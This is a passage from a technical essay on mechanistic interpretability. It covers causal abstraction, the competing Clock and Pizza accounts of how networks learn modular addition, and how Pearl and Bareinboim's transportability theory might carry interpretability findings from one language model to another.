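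Ablation also affected the two models differently. The researchers disabled the chosen heads by setting to zero the parameters that determine where they attend, and compared the damage with that from disabling other heads in the same layers. In Pythia-14M, disabling the chosen heads reduced explained variance by about 0.03 more than disabling the others, a large loss for a model that reaches only 0.15. In Pythia-410M, the difference was about 0.001 on average, and there was none in the layer that performed best. This may be because the larger model has 16 times as many heads, so others could do the same work. Although their attention matches, the two sets of heads do not meet the criterion that removing them should change behaviour in a similar way.

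### Causal abstraction

A stricter account of sameness starts from the algorithm that a network carries out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a complicated network. The algorithm consists of variables and rules for computing each one from others. An alignment assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable, with a rule for translating the neurons' activations into a value of that variable. Some neurons may be left over. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on it has the same result as the matching intervention on the network:

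$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the corresponding intervention $\omega(i)$. "Solve" gives the values that all the parts take once the computation has run, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

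Two networks then share an algorithm if the same algorithm is an abstraction of each, where each network can have its own alignment to the algorithm. The networks may differ in size, depth and which heads implement the algorithm, so the arbitrary numbering of heads doesn't matter.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task about four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$, whether the first pair matches, then $Y_2$, whether the second pair does, and finally whether $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal. To find out whether a certain group of neurons holds $Y_1$, researchers can perform an interchange intervention:

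1. They choose a base input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Here $Y_1$ is true and $Y_2$ is false, so the answer is "false".
2. They choose a source input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Now $Y_1$ is false and $Y_2$ is true, and the answer is again "false".
3. They run the network on the source input and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold $Y_1$.
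4. They run it on the base input, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
5. They make the same swap in the algorithm. With $Y_1$ from the source and $Y_2$ from the base, both variables are false, so the algorithm's answer is "true".

If the network also outputs "true", it has passed one trial. The example is a useful test because both inputs give "false" on their own, so the network cannot pass by repeating either of its ordinary outputs. This procedure is activation patching, with the result compared against a prediction.

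Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 base-source pairs. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes every trial, including those that swap both variables at once. Trained networks usually score below 100%, so whether two of them share an algorithm becomes a matter of degree. Two networks that each agree with the algorithm on 90% of swaps may fail on different ones, and so disagree with each other on as many as 20%.

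The criterion also depends on how detailed the algorithm is. A simpler algorithm for the shapes task computes $Y_1$ and then derives the answer in one step from $Y_1$ and the last two shapes. A network that passes the test for the full algorithm also passes for the simpler one, which does not include $Y_2$. If the algorithm has no intermediate variables, the test only checks whether the network gives the right answers, so any two networks that solve the task count as sharing it. A claim that two models share an algorithm therefore has to specify which intermediate steps it covers.

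### When matching is too flexible

So far each variable has had its own neurons, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers handle this by changing coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe two values stored along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither neuron holds just one value, but after rotating the axes back, researchers can read and swap each value separately. In distributed alignment search, they use training to find a suitable rotation, swap activations in the new coordinates, and rotate the result back.

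A rotation is a linear map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for interventions with values that actual inputs can produce. The proof rests on five assumptions:

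- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations in each layer identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute from them whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can translate the new values into activations that make the network give the predicted answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network gets its answers.

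Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in experiments. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks one. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. In a small network for a task like the one with shapes, the most complex map reached more than 80% even with random parameters, although there were only two possible answers.

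By this loose standard, a trained model and an untrained one share an algorithm, so sharing it gives no reason to expect anything of either model. Some uses of causal abstraction can still be informative. When only rotations were allowed, the match in Pythia-410M rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was close to perfect only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues admit that they find this intuitively convincing but cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map, too, may have learned part of the answer.

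Their results also suggest two checks. One is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, because a good match there must come from the map and not from anything the network learned. The other is to test the map on inputs that differ in kind from its training inputs, since the maps did generalise to unseen inputs of the same kind. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low.

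Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. When comparing two models, this assumption has to hold for both. If one stores a variable along a straight direction and the other along a curve, the linear test will find the algorithm in the first and miss it in the second, even if both networks go through the same steps.

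## When the same behaviour comes from different mechanisms

Two networks that solve the same task perfectly may not solve it in the same way. The best-known example comes from networks that only add numbers on a clock face. These networks are so small that researchers can test every possible input, yet researchers still disagree about whether they use one algorithm or several.

### Adding on a circle

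In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 = 1, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network memorised its training pairs early on but needed around 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the others.

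The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which determines the order of the numbers around the circle. The attention heads and the MLP then add the two angles by means of trigonometric identities. For example, they can get the cosine of the combined angle by multiplying the two cosines and subtracting the product of the two sines. Finally, every candidate answer $c$ gets the score

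$$Q_{abc} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. One circle barely separates the answers, because with a modulus of 113 the best wrong answer scores about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that lies next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on the others.

A weighted sum of five such terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while ablating all the other frequencies improved it slightly. They found broadly similar results in networks with other depths and prime moduli.

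### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. Some used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and the sum determines which line through the centre it falls on, so a network can find the answer from the "slice" that contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm. Its scores are

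$$Q_{abc} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

This is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On an ordinary clock face, with $p=12$ and $k=1$, four pairs that all add up to 8 give these scores for the correct answer:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
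| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The Pizza then scores every candidate answer zero, so its scores are the same for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the most distant pairs the correct answer still scores only about 0.03.

Pizza networks nevertheless reach 100% accuracy because they use several circles, and a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. The two algorithms respond differently to intervention. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain values of $a-b$, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. With three circles left, the Clock network still scored 100% and the Pizza network 91.4%. Someone who had studied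 only the Clock network would have wrongly predicted how these interventions affect the Pizza network, even though the two networks behave identically without intervention.

A good fit to the scores is weak evidence for either algorithm. On the Pizza network's isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, but the Clock formula still explained about 75% because the two formulas share a factor.

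To find out what moves a network from one algorithm to the other, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's matrix of attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. At $\alpha=1$ the network has ordinary attention, and at $\alpha=0$ every token gets the same weight whatever the input. The Clock has to multiply coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible because its weights depend on the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the MLP computes easily. Networks with a low $\alpha$ mostly learned the Pizza and those with a high $\alpha$ the Clock. In wider networks the transition came at a higher $\alpha$, so it is possible to turn a Clock into a Pizza just by widening the network. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

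Zhong and colleagues found that only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved modular addition met their criterion for using circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the two-dimensional circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites theirs among them. Part of the conflict may come from their strict threshold. They required the main directions of variation in the embeddings to match single waves almost perfectly, so a network that blended two frequencies in one direction would fail. But they also found embeddings that formed lines and three-dimensional curves, and did not explain how those networks worked.

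### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is the simplest kind of what mathematicians call a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards are another group, because one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used such groups to test whether an algorithm recurs across related tasks. They proposed that a network represents each element $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It then gives each candidate $c$ the score

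$$Q_{abc} = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The correct answer has the highest score. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

Each group has a fixed list of basic representations that a network can use. In modular addition these correspond to the frequencies, and the group of shuffles of five cards has six, excluding the trivial one. Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. In every case, the representations a network used explained at least 93% of the variance in its embedding and output parameters. But the representations, their number and the order in which the network learned them varied from seed to seed. Over 50 seeds on the five-card group, MLPs most often used two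 representations but sometimes more. Transformers consistently used fewer than MLPs, although they had more parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning shared principles, and against strong universality, meaning the same features and circuits in every network. The distinction matters for predicting the effect of an intervention. In the network they studied most closely, ablating the component for the combined element in one representation, called "standard", raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Doing the same for "sign" raised it only to 0.0009. A network that had learned another representation in place of "standard" would have no such component to ablate. The theory identifies the candidate representations, but researchers still have to find out which of them the target model uses.

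In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival reading of networks trained on permutations. If each permutation is a shuffle of a deck of cards, the shuffles that leave the fourth card in place form a subgroup, and its cosets sort all the shuffles by where the fourth card ends up. On this reading, the network's circuits are built around cosets like these, and the network doesn't need to multiply matrices. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say that Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same training conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and regard the result as refuting the claim that matrix multiplication is universal.

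Both readings can fit many of the same measurements because a table showing where each card goes is itself a matrix representation of the shuffle, and it splits into a constant part and the "standard" representation. A network that tracked only the destinations of cards would therefore appear to use "standard" in its embeddings and outputs. The two readings differ in the step in between, from $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ to $\rho(ab)$. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the result of this step was present in the MLP, but they worked out the multiplication explicitly only for one-dimensional representations. Their evidence is stronger for the algorithm's inputs and outputs than for how the network gets from one to the other.

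### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, the remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10, because each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset and 10 is the only number in both.

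A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful divisors, and so no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined had circles with frequencies 17 and 3. The nearest neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17 on the circle with frequency 17, and 30 and 49 on the circle with frequency 3. If one group of neurons favours 3, 10 and 17 and another favours 10, 30 and 49, then 10 is the only number that both groups favour.

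This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that with probability at least $q$ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a 90% chance of a 10% margin, this gives five frequencies with a modulus of 59 and only nine with a modulus of 5,900. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, except in an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. That network uses every available frequency, which is 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

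The claim of a single algorithm is less demanding than it sounds, because a neuron that takes a sinusoidal input fits the description almost automatically. McCracken and colleagues note that every such neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Most of the evidence is therefore about the sinusoids. They fitted simple waves to the neurons of networks with various widths, depths and training settings, and found that replacing the neurons with the fitted waves mostly left accuracy unchanged. One result supports the remainder theorem in particular. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, networks used the frequencies that correspond to those cosets more often than other frequencies.

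They draw a comparison with breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. In the same way, the Clock and the Pizza would be two implementations of one algorithm. This interpretation is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues reported.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that the two implementations differ. The team is largely the same as the earlier paper's, so this is not an independent check. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. In both networks, these inputs formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close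 together, which was supposedly the mark of a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

Both teams looked at the same trained networks, so their disagreement can't come from a difference between models. Zhong and colleagues classified the networks by their final scores, and explicitly defined the Pizza by its pattern of outputs rather than the circuit that computes it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classified them by what enters the first layer of neurons. Two networks can have similar inputs to that layer and still produce different outputs.

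Their own appendix contains evidence that the two kinds of network still differ. They trained hundreds of networks with constant and with ordinary attention, and compared the two groups using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was below 0.04 for the location of the neurons' strongest responses, but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores alike. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carried a term in $a+b$, which requires the kind of multiplication that defines the Clock. The pure Clock may well be an idealisation, but the two networks still fail differently when only one circle is left, even though their first layers are similar.

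The choice of method can also make one mechanism look like two. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested an algorithm unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the analyses' use of a transform suited to addition. Multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents, and modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since $2 = 3^2$ and $6 = 3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

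### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn to add from general training text, and researchers have given several accounts of how they do it. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each recognise a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues found that models represent numbers using waves of different frequencies. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLPs use low frequencies to approximate the answer's size, while attention uses high frequencies for modular arithmetic, such as working out whether the answer is even.

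Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that models store numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for magnitude, and add $a$ and $b$ by constructing the helix for $a+b$ from the helices for $a$ and $b$. The same year, Anthropic described two parallel paths for addition in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, one that roughly estimates the sum and one that computes its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

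| Account | Models |
|---|---|
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Waves (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning, GPT-J, Phi-2; extended to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Rough and exact paths (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

GPT-J appears in three of the four rows and Pythia-6.9B in two, so the contrast between heuristics and a helix can't be due to the choice of models. The two accounts seem to differ mostly in level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model stores numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons respond to. A neuron that reads a circle with a period of 10 and fires on one part of it will respond to certain last digits, and one that reads the straight part of the helix will respond to numbers in a certain range,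 so each would look like a heuristic if examined alone.

Each account would then be partial, and both would resemble the two paths in Claude and the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues, where several imprecise tests together leave one answer. This reconciliation is a conjecture, but an experiment on GPT-J could test it. If it is right, removing the period-10 circle from the helix should stop the neurons that respond to last digits from distinguishing them, but should not affect the neurons that respond to size. If the last-digit neurons were unaffected, they would have to get their information elsewhere, and the two accounts would describe separate mechanisms.

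The comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to interpret, because both the model and the method differ from those in the other studies. Outside researchers can't repeat the analyses of GPT-J on this closed model. Even open models differ in ways that might matter for arithmetic. *Close enough?* notes that Llama 3 8B treats a three-digit number such as 347 as one token, so the model doesn't receive the digits separately.

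A model can also solve a modular task without the algorithm that small networks learn for it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, a small network trained on addition modulo 12 would compute 2 from 8 and 6 in one step. Llama first computes the ordinary sum, 14, with a mechanism it also uses for other additions, then converts it to 2, or February. Both systems represent numbers by waves, so that feature carries over from the small networks, but the algorithm built on it does not. The study does not assume that its result holds for models other than Llama-3.1-8B.

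### What a transferable description can contain

A description meant to hold across networks has to specify which quantities the network computes from its input and how the answer depends on them, without reference to particular frequencies or heads. For modular addition, the description might be that the network represents each number by waves of a few frequencies and adds up scores that all peak at the right answer. In terms of causal abstraction, this is an algorithm with blanks for the frequencies, which researchers have to fill in by examining the target model.

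Making the description coarser extends it to more networks but leaves it with less to predict. For the networks that add modulo 59, the trade-off looks like this:

| Description | Where it holds | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The network adds modulo 59 | Every network that solves the task | Correct answers, as long as nobody intervenes |
| It adds up scores from waves of a few frequencies | Most tested networks with a trainable embedding | Roughly how many frequencies it uses, and that removing them all destroys the skill |
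| It does this by averaging points on circles (Pizza) | Mainly networks with weak attention, or wide ones | That certain differences between $a$ and $b$ cause errors when only one circle is left |
| It averages points on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 | One trained network | That pairs 26 apart are among the most error-prone when only the circle with frequency 17 is left |

McCracken and colleagues are right that the second description unites the Clock and the Pizza, but it also omits differences between them, as Zhong and colleagues argue. Which description to use depends on what one wants to predict in the target model. Knowing that a network uses waves is enough to predict that it will lose the ability to add when all its frequencies are removed. To predict which sums will go wrong after a partial intervention, one also has to know whether the network is closer to a Clock or to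 a Pizza, which the training task doesn't determine.

Sometimes the missing detail is visible in a network's outputs. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, and anyone who can see the scores can check this without access to the activations. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure from 0 to 1, which was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network. The measure is an imperfect guide to a network's design, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that its values overlap substantially between networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention.

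## Formal conditions for transporting a causal effect

Researchers who know that a network "adds up scores from waves of a few frequencies" know what to look for in a target model. They still have no rule for reusing a number, such as the drop in accuracy after an ablation, in a model where nobody has measured it. Medicine and the social sciences have the same problem whenever a trial takes place in one population and the decision concerns another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a formal theory of when results from one population can justifiably be applied to another. They define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from a population in which researchers can experiment to one in which they can only observe.

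### Threats and licences

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on generalisation mostly lists threats, meaning things that may go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. It rarely states licensing assumptions, meaning conditions that, if true, would permit the transfer. They think researchers have good reasons for this. Listing threats seems prudent, while stating an assumption invites critics to think of cases where it fails. Researchers can also describe threats in plain English, but to state a licensing assumption they need a formal language for the ways in which two populations can differ.

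Interpretability papers also tend to include threats to transport, such as "these results may not extend to larger models", without giving a licence, meaning a condition under which the result does transport. A licence would have the form "the effect is the same in any model that shares these properties with the studied model", and a reader could then check whether a given target model qualifies.

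### Los Angeles and New York

Suppose researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where they can collect data but can't experiment. Let $X$ be the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ a third variable they measure in both cities. $P$ stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and $P^*$ for probabilities in New York. The researchers want to find $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of outcomes if everyone in New York received treatment $x$. Pearl and Bareinboim go through three versions of this problem. In each, the data on $Z$ differ between the cities, but the right way to handle the difference depends on what $Z$ is.

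In the first version $Z$ is age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers can take the effect for each age group from the trial and weight it by the share of New Yorkers in that group:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first factor comes from the experiment in Los Angeles and the second from ordinary population data in New York. Demographers have made such adjustments for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add an account of the assumptions behind them. Those assumptions can fail, as they do in the next version.

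Now let $Z$ be language proficiency. It influences neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it correlates with both because all three depend on age, which nobody measured. Suppose that the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers simply acquire their language skills earlier. The difference in $Z$ then has no bearing on the treatment, and the result from Los Angeles applies as it stands:

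$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x)).$$

Weighting by language skill would introduce an error here. Skilled people in Los Angeles tend to be older, so giving them more weight would mean treating New Yorkers as older than they are.

But the difference in skill could also arise because New Yorkers are older. The unadjusted result would then be wrong, and weighting by skill would not generally correct it, because a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill would probably differ in age. The researchers cannot tell from the data on $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ which of the two situations they are in, so they have to know why the cities differ as well as by how much.

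In the third version $Z$ is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease, such as cholesterol in heart disease. The treatment also affects the disease in other ways. People in New York respond to the treatment with a different change in the marker, but a given marker level has the same consequences in both cities. The formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x).$$

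The weights are now the proportions of people at each marker level among New Yorkers who choose to take the treatment, because the treatment changes the marker. This requires that no hidden factor influences both who takes the treatment and their marker level.

The choice of weights can change the prediction considerably, as in this invented example. Suppose 80% of treated patients with a high marker recover, and 40% of those with a low one. In Los Angeles, 60% of treated patients have a high marker, so 64% recover. In New York, only 30% do, so the third formula predicts $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If only 10% of all New Yorkers, treated or not, have a high marker, the first formula would give 0.44, which is wrong because it includes the marker levels of untreated people.

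### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge by adding to a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs to each variable from each of its direct causes. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and from unmeasured background factors. The two populations share the diagram, but some of the functions or background factors may differ. A selection diagram marks each variable for which these may differ by adding a node, called a selection node, with an arrow to that variable. In the first example the selection node points to age, in the second to language skill, and in the third to the marker.

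Leaving out a selection node assumes that the two populations do not differ at that point, while including one only allows for a possible difference. In the age example, the outcome has no selection node, so people of the same age are assumed to respond alike in both cities. If that is false, the first formula gives a wrong answer however large the trial was.

A researcher who is unsure should therefore add the node. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), which applies the theory to agents that learn by trial and error, points out that this caution never invalidates a conclusion. It does make conclusions harder to reach. If every variable has a selection node, the researcher cannot assume that the populations share any mechanism and must rely on observations of the target alone. A selection node on the treatment itself, however, does not make the effect harder to transport.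 If the cities differ only in who tends to take the treatment, the effect is the same in both, because randomisation overrides people's own choices.

### Which effects can be transported

An effect is transportable if researchers can compute it uniquely from observations and experiments in the studied population and observations in the target population. The answer has to be the same for every pair of populations that fits the selection diagram.

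By the main theorem, an effect is transportable if its expression in the target population can be rewritten so that no single term contains both $do$ and $s^*$, the symbol that marks a reference to the target. The rewriting uses the do-calculus, a set of three rules for dropping or exchanging terms in such expressions. In the resulting formula, terms with $do$ come from the experiments in the studied population, and terms with $s^*$ come from observing the target.

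For the age example, one first splits the effect by age:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\,P(z \mid do(x), s^*).$$

Both terms still contain $do$ and $s^*$. In the first, the selection node can reach the outcome only through age, and the term already conditions on age, so $s^*$ drops out. In the second, the treatment can't change anyone's age, so $do(x)$ drops out, leaving the first transport formula.

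The test is sufficient, and Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that it is also necessary for effects of the form $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, so if no such formula exists, the effect is not transportable. The theorem doesn't give an order for applying the rules, and the simpler step-by-step procedure in the 2014 paper can miss some transportable effects. A companion paper, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013), shows that an effect is transportable exactly when the selection diagram does not contain a certain pattern, and gives an algorithm that finds the transport formula whenever there is one.

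The effect can't be transported from Los Angeles to New York if the cities may differ in how the outcome responds to the treatment, so that a selection node points to $Y$, and a hidden factor such as wealth influences both who gets treated and who recovers. The trial in Los Angeles doesn't establish the response in New York. Observational data from New York don't establish it either, because wealth might explain why treated people there do better. A larger sample of the same kinds of data wouldn't help. The researchers would need an experiment in New York or a further assumption.

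Further assumptions can help because the general theory allows for the possibility that any variable changes the effect of any other. If researchers are willing to assume, say, that wealth and treatment contribute independently and additively to recovery, they may be able to transport effects that the general theory rules out. Completeness is also relative to the diagram. The algorithm finds a formula whenever the diagram allows one, but researchers must supply the diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that they may have only part of the knowledge needed to draw it.

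### One model, new prompts

The simplest application to language models is to keep the model and change the prompts. The parameters stay the same, so every function from the prompt to the output does too, and the only selection node points to the prompts. Anyone can verify that these mechanisms are the same by checking that the parameters haven't changed, whereas in the example of the two cities, the claim that some mechanism is the same is an assumption about human bodies.

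The first transport formula then applies, with the type of prompt in place of age. If researchers know how much a sentiment vector changes the output on film reviews and on restaurant reviews, they can predict its average effect on any mixture of the two. This is useful when they know roughly what people ask a model about but can't see the prompts, for example because the conversations are private. If they have the new prompts and the model's parameters, they can rerun the experiment instead.

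Weighting can still fail in two ways. The new prompts may include a type that the study left out, such as legal letters, for which no measured effect exists. Or the researchers may have sorted the prompts by the wrong property. For example, the effect may depend on a review's subject when they recorded only its length. If long reviews were mostly about films in the study but are mostly about restaurants in the new set, weighting by length gives a wrong answer. Length, like language skill, is then a proxy for something unmeasured, and the relationship between the two differs across the sets of prompts.

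### Two models, two diagrams

The functions themselves differ between models. The natural diagram for a transformer has one variable per layer or head, with arrows following the computation. If two networks have the same design but started from different seeds, their parameters differ in every layer, so every variable gets a selection node. The theory then justifies no transfer between them, even if they behave almost identically.

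A case with fewer selection nodes shows another difficulty. Suppose a developer retrains only the first 10 layers of a 24-layer model. Researchers have ablated a head in layer 5 of the original and want to know what the same ablation would do in the retrained model. The activations after layer 10 resemble the biological marker. Retraining may have changed how they respond to the ablation, but layers 11 to 24 still turn them into an output exactly as before.

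The third formula would require these activations from cases where the new model's head is ablated without anyone intervening, just as some New Yorkers take the treatment on their own. Such cases never occur in a network. Activation patching has a similar problem, because observation never shows the same prompt with two different values of one component. Passive data about a network therefore contain much less information about interventions than passive data about a city.

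The theory is also designed for researchers who can observe all the relevant variables in the target but can't intervene on them, which is rare with language models. Someone who can record an open model's activations can usually overwrite them too, so they can run the experiment directly. Outsiders who study a closed model can neither record its activations nor overwrite them.

Models of different depth do not share a causal diagram. Bareinboim and Pearl require the functions in both populations to take the same inputs, but allow the functions themselves to differ in any way. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting as one with the same variables, diagram and meaning for each intervention. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and Pythia-6.9B, which has 32, meet none of these conditions. Pythia's layer 20 has no counterpart in GPT-2 small, and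 ablating layer 12 removes the last layer of GPT-2 small but a layer less than halfway up Pythia.

Pearl and Bareinboim allow the populations' diagrams to differ in some of their arrows. In that case, one starts from the target's diagram and adds the selection nodes to it. They set aside harder cases, such as populations in which cause and effect run in opposite directions. But an extra arrow between two variables already in the diagrams is a much smaller difference than 20 extra layers in a language model.

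Causal abstraction can provide a shared diagram. If both models carry out the same algorithm, the algorithm's variables can serve as the diagram's nodes. In the task described earlier, one such variable is whether the first two shapes match. Selection nodes then mark the steps that the two models may carry out differently. Researchers would still have to intervene on the target model to find the neurons that hold each variable.

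### A diagram of how models come about

Another option is to leave the inside of the network out of the diagram and draw the process that produced it:

$$(A, D, \theta, T) \rightarrow W \rightarrow M \rightarrow B.$$

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture ($A$), training data ($D$) and starting parameters ($\theta$). Here $A$ includes tokenization, and a fourth input, $T$, is the post-training. These four inputs produce the final weights $W$. The weights determine the mechanism $M$, which produces the behaviour $B$.

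In this diagram, each model instance is one case, like a patient in the trial. The ablation is the treatment, the resulting change in behaviour is the outcome, and design choices such as the architecture correspond to the patient's age. The diagram can now cover models of different depth because depth is one of the values that can vary. Two populations of models, such as the open models of 2024 and today's commercial chatbots, differ in their mixture of designs, so the selection nodes point to $A$, $D$ and $T$.

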